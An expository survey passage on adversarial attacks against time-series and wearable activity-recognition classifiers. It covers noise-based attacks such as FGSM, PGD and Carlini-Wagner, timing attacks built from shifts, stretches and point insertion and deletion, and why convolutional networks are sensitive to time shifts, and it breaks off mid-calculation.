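# Temporal distortion attacks on time-series classifiers and wearable activity recognition

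## Sensor classifiers and adversarial examples

A time-series classifier assigns a label to a sequence of measurements in time order, such as an electrocardiogram, a recording of engine noise or two seconds of movement from a smartwatch. Like image classifiers, the neural networks that now do much of this work can err when someone deliberately alters an input, even though the correct label has not changed. Most such attacks add a little noise to each reading and leave its time step unchanged. Temporal distortion attacks instead change the timing by shifting the signal, stretching or compressing parts of it, or inserting and deleting steps, while keeping the sequence of values nearly intact. Human activity recognition (HAR) means labelling what a person is doing from sensor data, mainly from worn accelerometers and gyroscopes. Timing matters a good deal in HAR because people walk at different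 paces, and each person's pace varies.

### From sensor to label

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset that later benchmarks still include, shows the usual pipeline. Thirty volunteers wore a phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down, and the researchers labelled the recordings by hand from video. The phone's accelerometer measured acceleration, including gravity, along three axes, and its gyroscope measured rotation about three axes. Both sensors took 50 readings per second on each axis. After filtering out noise, the researchers cut the stream into windows of 128 readings (2.56 seconds), each overlapping the next by half.

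A window $X$ has $n$ channels and $T$ time steps. With the accelerometer alone, $n = 3$ and $T = 128$, so the classifier's input is 384 numbers.

A one-dimensional convolutional network turns that block into a label by sliding short filters along the time axis. A filter of length 8 over three channels multiplies 24 readings (0.16 seconds of movement) by 24 learned weights, adds up the products, moves one step along and repeats. This produces a new series with high values where the window resembles the filter's pattern, and later layers apply more filters to that series. In one common design, the fully convolutional network, the last stage averages each filter's output over the whole window, converts the averages into one probability per class, and picks the most probable class as the label.

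More recent pipelines have the same structure but different settings. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) uses smartwatch recordings from both wrists and both ankles, again at 50 Hz. It divides them into windows of 50 readings, which overlap by half during training but not when the model is in use.

### Errors without an attacker

Such classifiers make errors in ordinary use. Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an Activity Type Recognition Model Classifying Daily Physical Behavior*, trained a model on healthy young adults and tested it on 18 people aged 70 to 95. The model, which used decision trees rather than a neural network, correctly identified 92% of the walking by participants without walking aids and 77% of the walking by the five who used them. It classified one participant's 100-second walk with a walker as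 cycling in 20 consecutive windows. Ustad and colleagues presume that a forward lean and slow stepping made the signal resemble pedalling. Five people is a small sample, but the error disappeared once the training data included older adults.

A badly placed sensor can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a slow gait can. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, trained a convolutional network on recordings in which experimenters had attached nine sensors to each subject, and tested it on recordings in which the subjects put on three of the nine themselves. Accuracy was 0.547 on new people and only 0.584 on subjects already in the training data, so testing on new people was not the main problem. Re-estimating the network's normalisation statistics on the new recordings raised accuracy on new people to 0.808, and also rotating the sensor axes back to their training orientation raised it to 0.955. Tang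 calls such a shift silent because the model still produces a label for every window.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, sort natural variation into changes of person, body position, dataset and time. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, cite accuracy drops of up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets. Of the four kinds of change, position seems to matter most. Napoli and Borin measured how easily a simple classifier tells two sets of recordings apart, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. The score averaged 0.912 when the same people carried the phone in a different place on the body, and 0.781 when the recordings came from different studies with roughly the same phone position.

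Malicious alterations differ from accidental ones, such as those caused by a loose strap or a slow walker, even when the altered signals look similar. Accidental changes are not chosen to defeat the model, so average accuracy over many wearers is a fair measure of their harm. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm from an attack, because the attacker picks a change that makes this particular model fail. Timing changes can be accidental or malicious, since a slower rhythm may come from the wearer's gait or be deliberate.

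### Measuring the size of a change

Let $f$ be the classifier and $X$ a window that $f$ correctly gives its true label $y$. An altered window $X'$ is an adversarial example if

$$d(X, X') \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(X') \ne y, \qquad \text{and the true label of } X' \text{ is still } y.$$

The tester chooses the distance $d$ and the budget $\varepsilon$, and a program can check the first two conditions. The last condition, label preservation, depends on the activity itself. Researchers commonly leave it out of the formula and assume that a small $\varepsilon$ will preserve the label. For instance, the definition in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) requires only a bounded distance and a changed prediction.

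For pointwise noise, $X' = X + \delta$, where $\delta$ holds one added value per reading, and a norm of $\delta$ serves as the distance. Take the four-point series $X = (0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$ and the noise $\delta = (0.1,\ -0.2,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. The three usual norms give three different sizes:

- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes: $0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5$.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04} = 0.3$.
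- $\ell_\infty$ takes the largest single change: $0.2$.

The choice of norm also determines how the attacker can distribute the noise across readings. An $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.2 allows all four readings to change by up to 0.2 each, whereas an $\ell_1$ bound of 0.5 allows a single reading to change by 0.5 if the others stay the same.

### Three attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss $L$, a number that is high when the prediction is wrong. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise $L$. The gradient $\nabla_X L$ gives, for each reading, the direction in which to push. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only its sign, in what they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

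$$X' = X + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X, y)\big).$$

If the signs for the four-point series are $(+, -, +, +)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the series becomes $(0.3,\ 0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ after a single gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps work using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Adding noise of size $\varepsilon$ to each input, with signs that match those of the weights, raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.05$, the sum rises by 0.12 for a series of 24 readings and by 1.92 for an activity window of 384 readings, though no single reading moves by more than 0.1. They claim that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same accumulation to occur.

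Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(X^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget after every step. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound, it clips each reading to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. From these image experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

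PGD fixes the budget and looks for a high loss. The Carlini and Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_\delta\ D(X, X + \delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(X + \delta) = t.$$

In practice, the attack replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for missing the target, and a constant $c$ weights that penalty against the distance. It has versions that measure distance with $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_0$, where $\ell_0$ is the number of readings changed.

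### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, so they require access to the model's internals, which is called the white-box setting. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but researchers differ on what the attacker may still have. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, allow their black-box attacker only the predicted labels, on series outside the model's training set. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also call a transfer attack black-box, in which they craft adversarial examples on one network and test them on a second network trained on the same data. Their setting is much easier for the attacker, so a "black-box" result means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had.

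Adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task often have similar gradient directions, according to Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) in *GENADA*. They recommend training the stand-in model, or surrogate, on the same data as the target and, if possible, giving it a similar architecture. Wearables complicate this because, as *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) points out, sensor electronics and body location also vary between systems.

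### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples that carry their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X, y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, X + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes open to the attacker. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that attack finds.

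The first practical results came from handwritten digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues lowered a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such examples. Two control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples. Random noise gave little protection against deliberately chosen changes, which is a reason to doubt that training on data from many wearers is enough to make a wearable classifier secure. Against the stronger PGD attack, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

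Any guarantee from this method covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues defined $\mathcal{S}$ as an $\ell_\infty$ ball around each image and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

### From images to time series

In 2019 two groups applied these attacks to time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine convolutional layers on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series that is the field's common benchmark. They then altered only the test series, using FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which runs the same loop as PGD but starts from the original series. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. On spectra of ham from two countries, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%, far worse than guessing between two classes. The same altered series also reduced the accuracy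 of a fully convolutional network, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, a set of electricity records with only 24 readings per series, was the second hardest dataset to attack. On the example series that the researchers examined from it, both methods needed an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.3, compared with the 0.1 used everywhere else. This is as expected from the $\varepsilon m n$ arithmetic. The choice of 0.1 is harder to justify. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adopted it heuristically from work on images, where a viewer can see at once whether the picture has changed, and used the same value for coffee spectra, engine noise and the power draw of kettles.

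Karim and colleagues wanted to attack classifiers that have no gradient at all. Their main example labels a series by its nearest neighbour in the training set under dynamic time warping (DTW), a dissimilarity that lets time steps match different time steps. The attack has two stages:

1. A small "student" network learns to imitate the target's outputs, a technique known as distillation. In the black-box version it learns from predicted labels alone.
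2. A second network, the generator, takes a series together with the student's gradient and produces an altered series. Its training loss penalises both the mean squared change and any failure to push the prediction towards a chosen class.

The researchers then tested the altered series on the real targets, a DTW classifier and a fully convolutional network, using 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals. The white-box attack on the network, which needs no student, found by far the most adversarial series. On the semiconductor dataset Wafer, it found 2,805, while the black-box attack found 543. The paper is inconsistent about which target better resisted the black-box attack, but on most datasets the attack found fewer adversarial series for the network than for the DTW classifier. The researchers found adversarial series for all 42 datasets, though for Trace they found none in three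 of the four settings until they changed the target class.

These results are weaker than they look, because they are counts that grow with the size of the test set and because the generator had no cap on its noise. On Wafer, the white-box attack on the network had a mean squared change of 0.42, or a typical displacement of about 0.65 per reading. That is more than six times the limit that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues imposed on data from the same archive.

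In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) later ran six white-box attacks on the archive's 2018 edition, with noise capped at ±0.1. PGD cut the accuracy of the InceptionTime network from 0.823 to 0.437. With adversarial training, which took 22 times as long as normal training, accuracy under PGD was 0.538. Baronov and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run an attack by training a generator that produces the noise in a single pass and keeps it within an $\ell_\infty$ bound.

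All of these attacks keep each reading at its original time step. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) argues that added perturbations may not suit all time series, and edits the timing of pen strokes instead.

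## Shifts, stretches and edits in time, and attacks built only from them

One formula covers every form of temporal distortion. Let $X(t)$ be the readings on all channels at step $t$. For each step of the altered window, a function $\tau$ gives the moment in the original recording from which the reading comes:

$$X'(t) = X(\tau(t)).$$

If $\tau(t) = t$, the series is unchanged. $\tau$ may flatten, steepen or jump ahead, but it must never decrease, because a temporal distortion keeps events in order.

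Since $\tau(t)$ often falls between two readings, a program has to interpolate. If $k$ is the whole part of $\tau(t)$ and $w$ is the remainder, then

$$X'(t) = (1 - w)\,X(k) + w\,X(k+1).$$

Shifting the series $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$ by half a step with linear interpolation gives 0.55, 0.65 and 0.15. The fourth value would require a reading from beyond the end of the series. The peak of 0.9 is lost, so interpolation alters values a little, especially around sharp peaks.

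The common distortions differ only in $\tau$. The examples below assume windows of 128 readings at 50 Hz.

| Distortion | $\tau(t)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | $t + s$ | With $s = 10$, the window starts 0.2 seconds later |
| Uniform stretch | $at$ | With $a = 0.8$, about 102 readings spread over 128 steps and the movement looks slower |
| Smooth local warp | $t + u(t)$, where $u$ varies gradually | One stride takes longer and the next is shorter |
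| Sampling-rate change | $(f/f')\,t$ | A sensor running at $f' = 40$ Hz instead of $f = 50$ Hz packs 3.2 seconds of movement into 128 readings |
| Insertion of a step | Advances by two half steps at one point | A midpoint appears between two readings |
| Deletion of a step | Jumps by two steps at one point | One reading disappears and the later ones move up |

A sampling-rate change is a uniform stretch with a different cause. *Learning to Exploit Invariances in Clinical Time-Series Data using Sequence Transformer Networks* (Oh, Wang and Wiens, 2018) combines shift and stretch as $\tau(t) = \theta_1 t + \theta_0$. Its network can also produce a negative $\theta_1$, but that plays the signal backwards and so is not a temporal distortion.

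Martinez Lopez (2023), in *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis*, compares a local warp to a spring with some sections squeezed and others stretched. A warp of 128 readings could have 128 free values, but his construction uses far fewer. It divides the time axis into cells and gives each point a velocity that varies linearly within each cell and is continuous across cell borders. Each time step $t$ moves along the axis at the local velocity for a fixed period and ends at $\tau(t)$. Two steps would have the same velocity if they met, so neither can overtake the other and their order is preserved. In one of his examples, a warp with five cells has only four free values.

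Researchers use the word "warp" loosely. *A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification* (2025), on heart and brain signals, gives the formula $t' = t(1 + 0.2r)$ for a non-linear warp, with $r$ a random number between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. This formula does not produce a smooth local warp. Drawing $r$ once per signal stretches or compresses the whole signal uniformly by up to 10%, while drawing a new $r$ for each reading can put the readings out of order, since reading 100 can land anywhere from 90 to 110.

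### Filling the gap after a shift

Shifting a window by ten steps leaves ten positions empty. A tester can fill them in three ways, which test different things.

**Re-cutting** takes the missing readings from the surrounding recording, so the tester needs access to it. This is the most realistic option for wearables, because the pipeline cuts the stream into windows without regard to where a stride begins.

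**Circular rotation** moves the readings that fall off one end of the window to the other end, so $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$ becomes $(0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1,\ 0.2)$. Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, rotates the windows of the UCI smartphone dataset by up to 18 readings, or 0.36 seconds. Rotation is mathematically convenient. If $\hat{X}(r)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the window at frequency $r$, rotating by $s$ steps gives

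$$\hat{X}'(r) = e^{2\pi i r s/T}\,\hat{X}(r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\hat{X}'(r)| = |\hat{X}(r)|.$$

Rotation therefore has no effect on a classifier that uses only the magnitudes. Re-cutting the window can still change the classifier's output, because the new window contains new readings.

Rotation also creates a jump where the old end meets the old beginning. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) compares the two kinds of shift as ways of training a network to produce useful features. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on those features was 62.62% with random rotations and 67.17% with overlapping windows cut from the same series. The jump is one possible reason for the lower accuracy with rotations, and another is that the rotated versions overlapped less consistently.

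**Padding** fills the gap with invented values. Oh and colleagues repeat the last known value, while *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) shifts signals by up to a quarter of their length and pads them with very faint noise. Zeros are a poor choice for an accelerometer that records gravity, because zero on all three axes means free fall, and the classifier may react to that padding rather than to the shift. In image experiments, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that accuracy dropped significantly when a model was trained with one kind of padding and tested with another.

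### Amplitude scaling and frequency-domain noise

Amplitude scaling multiplies every reading by a constant without changing its time step. *Balancing Continual Learning and Fine-tuning for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) scales sensor data by multiplying a window by a random number, and also applies time warping, which smoothly alters the intervals between readings. "Scaling" can also mean a uniform stretch of the time axis, as it does in Oh and colleagues' list of invariances.

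Two attacks designed in the frequency domain add noise to individual values of a series and don't change its timing, though they are easy to mistake for timing attacks. The *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) learns a set of Fourier coefficients, converts them into an ordinary series $v$, and feeds the classifier $X + v$. Training randomly shifts $v$ in time, but not $X$, so that the same $v$ works at any alignment. SFAttack, from *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025), confines its noise to a shapelet, a short stretch of signal typical of a class.

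Any distortion can be written as additive, since $\delta = X' - X$ always exists. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) makes the same observation about images. But a noise attacker can give any reading a new value within the bound, while a timing attacker can choose only $\tau$, so the resulting values must either occur in the recording or lie between two neighbouring readings.

### One warp or one per channel

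The attacker can apply a common $\tau$ to all channels or a separate $\tau_c$ to each. Oh and colleagues use a common $\tau$. Within a single sensor, only a common $\tau$ makes physical sense, because the sensor's axes measure the same movement at the same instant.

Suppose a phone slowly makes a quarter turn, so that gravity passes from its x axis to its y axis. The readings go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in units of $g$, and their combined magnitude stays at 1. If an attacker delays only the y channel by the length of the turn, the reading at the end of the turn is $(0, 0)$, as it would be in free fall. Each channel looks normal by itself, but no phone at rest or in slow rotation produces this combination.

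Sensors on separate devices, such as one on the wrist and one on the ankle, have their own clocks, so a small offset between them is plausible even without an attacker. Warping each channel separately also makes the attacker's search much larger. A common shift of up to 18 readings either way has 37 possible values, while independent shifts of six channels have about 2.6 billion combinations.

### Searching for a harmful distortion

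A common shift and a uniform stretch are each set by one number, so an attacker can try every combination on a grid. With 37 shifts and 21 stretch factors between 0.9 and 1.1, each window has 777 versions. The attacker runs the classifier on every version and keeps one that it misclassifies. This grid search needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

An alternative to grid search is to follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, as PGD does for noise. Engstrom and colleagues compared the two on images, which they moved by about 10% and rotated by up to 30 degrees. Their grid had 775 combinations of shift and rotation, and the gradient attack took 200 steps. A standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.6% on unaltered images, 62.7% under the gradient attack and 2.8% under the grid search. Picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%, and this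 method was also more effective than the gradient attack on handwritten digits and ImageNet.

The gradient attack failed because the loss has many low peaks and flat areas as the image moves, and the search stops at the nearest peak. For noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that different starting points led to similar losses. A later image study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), confirmed the advantage of grid search and found that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly further.

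Rotation caused most of the drop in accuracy to 2.8%, and a time series has no equivalent of rotating a picture, so that figure does not predict accuracy on sensor data. With shifts alone, grid search left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 66.2%. The lesson about search probably does apply to sensors, because the loss on a repetitive signal such as walking is likely to rise and fall with every stride as the shift grows.

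Grid search becomes impractical for local warps. Ten free numbers with ten possible values each already give ten billion combinations, so the attacker has to use gradients. Interpolation makes this possible, because $X'(t)$ changes smoothly as $\tau(t)$ moves between two readings. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau(t)} = \sum_{c=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial X'_c(t)}\,\big(X_c(k+1) - X_c(k)\big).$$

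The first factor is the gradient that a noise attack would use, and the second is the slope of the signal. Where the signal is flat, moving a reading in time changes nothing, however sensitive the classifier is at that step. If this carries over to wearables, timing attacks should be able to change the signal very little when a person sits still and much more around the sharp impacts of walking. The slope also covers only the gap between two neighbouring readings, so the timing gradient contains no information about a better position one stride away.

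ADef, the image attack by Alaifari and colleagues, applies this rule in two dimensions. Let $F$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, which is negative while the classifier is right, and let $D(t)$ be the derivative of $F$ with respect to the displacement $u(t)$. The smallest displacement that should bring $F$ to zero, if $F$ were linear, is

$$u(t) = -\frac{F}{\sum_j D(j)^2}\,D(t).$$

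For a series with $F = -0.1$ and $D = (0.4,\ 0,\ 0.2)$, the sum of squares is 0.2 and the displacement is $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1)$ steps. ADef applies the displacement, recomputes $D$ and repeats until the label changes. It also smooths $u$ so that neighbouring pixels move together. On ImageNet, it fooled two networks on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images they had classified correctly. The largest pixel movement in each image averaged about 0.6 pixels, and the displacements concentrated on edges, where the slope is steep.

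A time-series version of ADef must also keep time steps in order, which ADef does not require of pixels. The warp $\tau(t) = t + u(t)$ increases only if $u$ never falls by a full step or more from one step to the next. Smoothing only makes violations less likely, while Martinez Lopez's velocity construction prevents them. Warping can also help a classifier. *Temporal Transformer Networks* (2019) describes a trainable module that warps each sequence before classification to make the classes easier to separate.

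### Inserting and deleting pen points

Tamura, Iwana and Lee, in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, avoid searching over a continuous $\tau$ and edit whole steps instead. They call their attack Adversarial Iterative Temporal Editing (AITE). Its input is the path of a pen tip, with two coordinates per time step. The attacker has a surrogate network and proceeds as follows:

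1. Score every time step by how much it supports the true class $y$, using Grad-CAM, a method for explaining predictions. An inner layer of the network produces series $A^k$, one per filter. Grad-CAM weights each series by the average gradient of the class score $z_y$ and adds them up:

$$s_t = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial A^k_t}.$$

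Here $T'$ is the length of the inner series. If the inner series is shorter than the input, the program interpolates the scores back to $T$ steps.

2. Find the two neighbouring points with the lowest average score and insert their midpoint.
3. Delete the point with the highest score, but never an endpoint or the point just inserted.
4. If the surrogate still predicts the true class, start another round, up to a maximum of $K$ rounds.

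Each round adds one point and removes one, so the length stays the same. In the series $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$, inserting a midpoint between the first two values and deleting 0.4 gives $(0.2,\ 0.55,\ 0.9,\ -0.1)$. The points between the insertion and the deletion also move. If the new point follows point 10 and point 30 is deleted, points 11 to 29 each move one step later. A single round can therefore shift a large part of the character, and some characters changed class after only one round.

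Tamura and colleagues tested AITE on digits and letters from the Unipen collection, with 50 points per character, and on CASIA, a set of 3,755 Chinese characters. They altered the characters using a convolutional network as the surrogate, then gave each altered character once to other networks, without using any feedback.

For comparison, they ran seven noise attacks on coordinates scaled to between $-1$ and $1$. On Unipen, PGD took 600 steps of size 0.001 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimised the $\ell_2$ distance over 600 steps with a confidence setting of 0, so any wrong answer counts, however small its margin. On CASIA, the limit was 0.03 and the number of steps was 400. The noise attack that transferred best on Unipen was 1D-TI-MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from step to step and smooths the gradient along the time axis. The table gives accuracy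 in percent.

| Attack | Digits: surrogate | Digits: Transformer | CASIA: surrogate | CASIA: second convolutional network | CASIA: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| PGD | 12.4 | 92.0 | 53.8 | 75.2 | 90.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.69 | 97.1 | 0.71 | 74.4 | 93.0 |
| 1D-TI-MI-FGSM | 67.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| AITE | 25.5 | 68.8 | 29.2 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

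When the attacker has access to the model, adding noise lowers accuracy more than AITE does. On the digits, the Carlini and Wagner attack reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0.69%, while AITE left it at 25.5%. The order reversed when the altered digits were given to a Transformer, a network with a very different design, whose accuracy was 97.1% under Carlini and Wagner and 68.8% under AITE. This comparison overstates AITE's advantage, because an attack that stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary is unlikely to fool another model. 1D-TI-MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison, and it left the Transformer's accuracy at 83.3%, still 14.5 points higher than under AITE.

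On CASIA the lead over the best noise attack is much larger, at more than 40 points for the Transformer. But the noise attacks had a tighter limit there than on Unipen, and Tamura and colleagues give no value for $K$, so the budgets are hard to compare.

They also state that AITE transfers better to another convolutional network than to other designs. Their CASIA figures contradict this, since accuracy fell further on the Transformer (to 47.9%) than on the second convolutional network (to 52.5%). The results for lower-case letters from Unipen do not fit the claim either, with accuracy at 70.5% on the other convolutional network, 62.0% on the Transformer and 59.7% on a recurrent network.

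Choosing edits by Grad-CAM score made the attack stronger than choosing them by the size of the loss gradient, but it also changed the characters more. Accuracy on the digits was 25.5% for the surrogate and 70.2% for the recurrent network with Grad-CAM, compared with 64.6% and 88.8% with the gradient. Structural similarity to the original characters, where 1 means identical images, was 0.746 with Grad-CAM and 0.849 with the gradient. The researchers attribute the larger changes to clustering. Points with high Grad-CAM scores tend to be next to each other, so deleting them removes a whole section of the stroke. The researchers did not test edits at random positions, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from targeting and how much from a general sensitivity to timing.

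The researchers drew each pen path as a 64-by-64 image and compared the images automatically, with no people judging the altered characters. On the digits, the attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit scored between 0.52 and 0.58 for similarity, well below AITE, but the Carlini and Wagner attack scored 0.760, slightly above AITE. This check suits handwriting because a reader sees the finished stroke, not the speed of the pen. An accelerometer window has no equivalent picture without a time axis, so the result does not establish that similar edits to a walking signal would go unnoticed.

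### Sensitivity to small shifts

A time shift alone can make a classifier fail. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) trained two convolutional networks on radar recordings of six activities, such as walking, falling and picking up an object. The input was a map of the body's speed towards or away from the radar over time. They stretched each test map to 148 time steps and kept a 128-step window, which they could shift by 0 to 20 steps without padding. When they used the worst shift for each recording, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.89 to 0.77 for the other.

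Czerkawski and colleagues put one step at about 4 milliseconds, or 8 for longer recordings. Twenty steps are still 16% of the network's input window, so the largest shifts are not small. Walking and falling were the most sensitive classes. The researchers suspect that the networks rely on the moment a person starts to move. If so, the networks could miss someone already walking when the window begins.

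In sound classification, shifting the input by 1% of the window changed many predictions. Fonseca, Ferraro and Serra (2021), in *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, shifted one-second excerpts from 1,000 clips by 10 milliseconds. Their baseline network kept the same top class for 82.0% of the clips, and for 74.0% when the shift was 50 milliseconds. These percentages measure consistency rather than accuracy, so even a change from a wrong answer to a right one lowers them. Every clip was shifted by the same amount, and an attacker who could choose the shift for each clip would change at least as many predictions.

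The evidence from heartbeats is weaker. In *Importance Attribution in Neural Networks by Means of Persistence Landscapes*, Ferrà, Casacuberta and Pujol (2023) added 187 zeros to each 187-reading heartbeat, dividing the zeros at random between the beginning and the end. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 96.77%, which doubles the error rate. They do not say whether they retrained the network on the longer signals, but they probably did, because its final layers would normally accept only one input length. If so, the result shows that variable positions make the task harder to learn, but gives little evidence about how a trained network handles an unexpected shift.

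For wearables, Maruyama's test on the UCI smartphone data combined a random circular shift in time, a random change of amplitude and a random rotation of the sensor axes in each test window. A simple classifier trained on raw readings scored 17.7%, about chance level for six classes. Features unaffected by circular shifts and amplitude raised this only to 44.1%, so the axis rotation probably caused much of the loss. Sensitivity also depends on the choice of features. *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that some families of hand-designed features stay stable under shifts or noise while others change sharply.

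### Why convolutional networks are not shift-invariant

A convolutional network can change its label when its input shifts in time, even though it applies the same filter at every time step. Oh and colleagues credit such networks with handling variable starting points efficiently, but sliding a filter only guarantees equivariance, which means that if the input moves by three steps, the filter's output also moves by three steps. Invariance would mean that the final label stays the same, and the other parts of the network can prevent that.

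*Don't Think It Twice* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem for networks that process overlapping sensor windows. Many networks add zeros to both ends of the window before each convolution to preserve its length. Outputs near the ends then depend on the zeros as well as the signal, so the same pattern produces different values at the edge than in the middle.

Pooling and striding do more damage. Max pooling with a length of 2 splits a series into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair. If a filter outputs $(0, 4, 4, 0)$, the pairs are $(0, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$, and pooling gives $(4, 4)$. If the signal arrives one step later, the output is $(0, 0, 4, 4)$ and pooling gives $(0, 4)$. The average drops from 4 to 2, although the pattern is the same. A stride of 2, which skips every other position, has a similar effect. Only shifts by a multiple of 2 move the output without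 changing its values, and after three such layers only multiples of 8 do. This may explain why one network in the radar study confused picking up an object with sitting down at shifts of 5, 9, 13 and 17 steps. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest overfitting to features in particular positions, but two layers that each halve the series would also produce a period of four.

The size of the error depends on how fast the signal changes between samples. For a signal with amplitude $A$ and no frequency above $f_{\max}$, sampled $f_s$ times per second, Kechris and colleagues bound the difference between neighbouring samples by

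$$|X(t+1) - X(t)| \le 2\pi A\,\frac{f_{\max}}{f_s}.$$

At 50 Hz, a 2 Hz rhythm with amplitude $A$ can change by at most $0.25A$ per step. After two layers that each halve the sampling rate, the limit rises to about $A$, so a shift of one position can have a large effect. The network's non-linear functions increase this effect by adding higher frequencies.

Dense layers, which often come last, have a separate weight for every position, so a pattern that moves from position 5 to position 6 contributes a different amount to the score. Averaging over time before the last layer, as the fully convolutional network does, removes this problem but leaves those caused by padding and striding. Classifiers other than neural networks can depend on position too. When *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (2025) misaligned the series in the UCR archive, CIF, which assumes that the informative part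 of the signal is at the same position in every series, was among the methods that degraded most. A method that searches for shapelets wherever they occur degraded least.

Fonseca and colleagues changed the pooling layers to smooth each series before discarding values, and to choose which positions to keep by their total magnitude, so that the choice moves with the signal. Consistency at a 10-millisecond shift rose from 82.0% to 92.5%. However, Demirel and Holz (2025) found in *Shifting the Paradigm* that methods developed for images do not make time-series networks shift-invariant and reduce performance on several tasks. The type of input may explain some of the disagreement, since Fonseca and colleagues' network takes spectrograms as input, and these resemble images more than raw accelerometer readings do.

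## Why norm bounds miss shifted and stretched signals

People take about two steps per second when they walk, so a 2 Hz sine wave is a crude model of a walking signal. Suppose its amplitude is 1, a sensor samples it at 50 Hz for 128 readings, and a tester re-cuts the window 3 readings (60 milliseconds) later. The phase moves by $\varphi = 2\pi \times 2 \times 0.06 \approx 0.754$ radians, and each reading changes by

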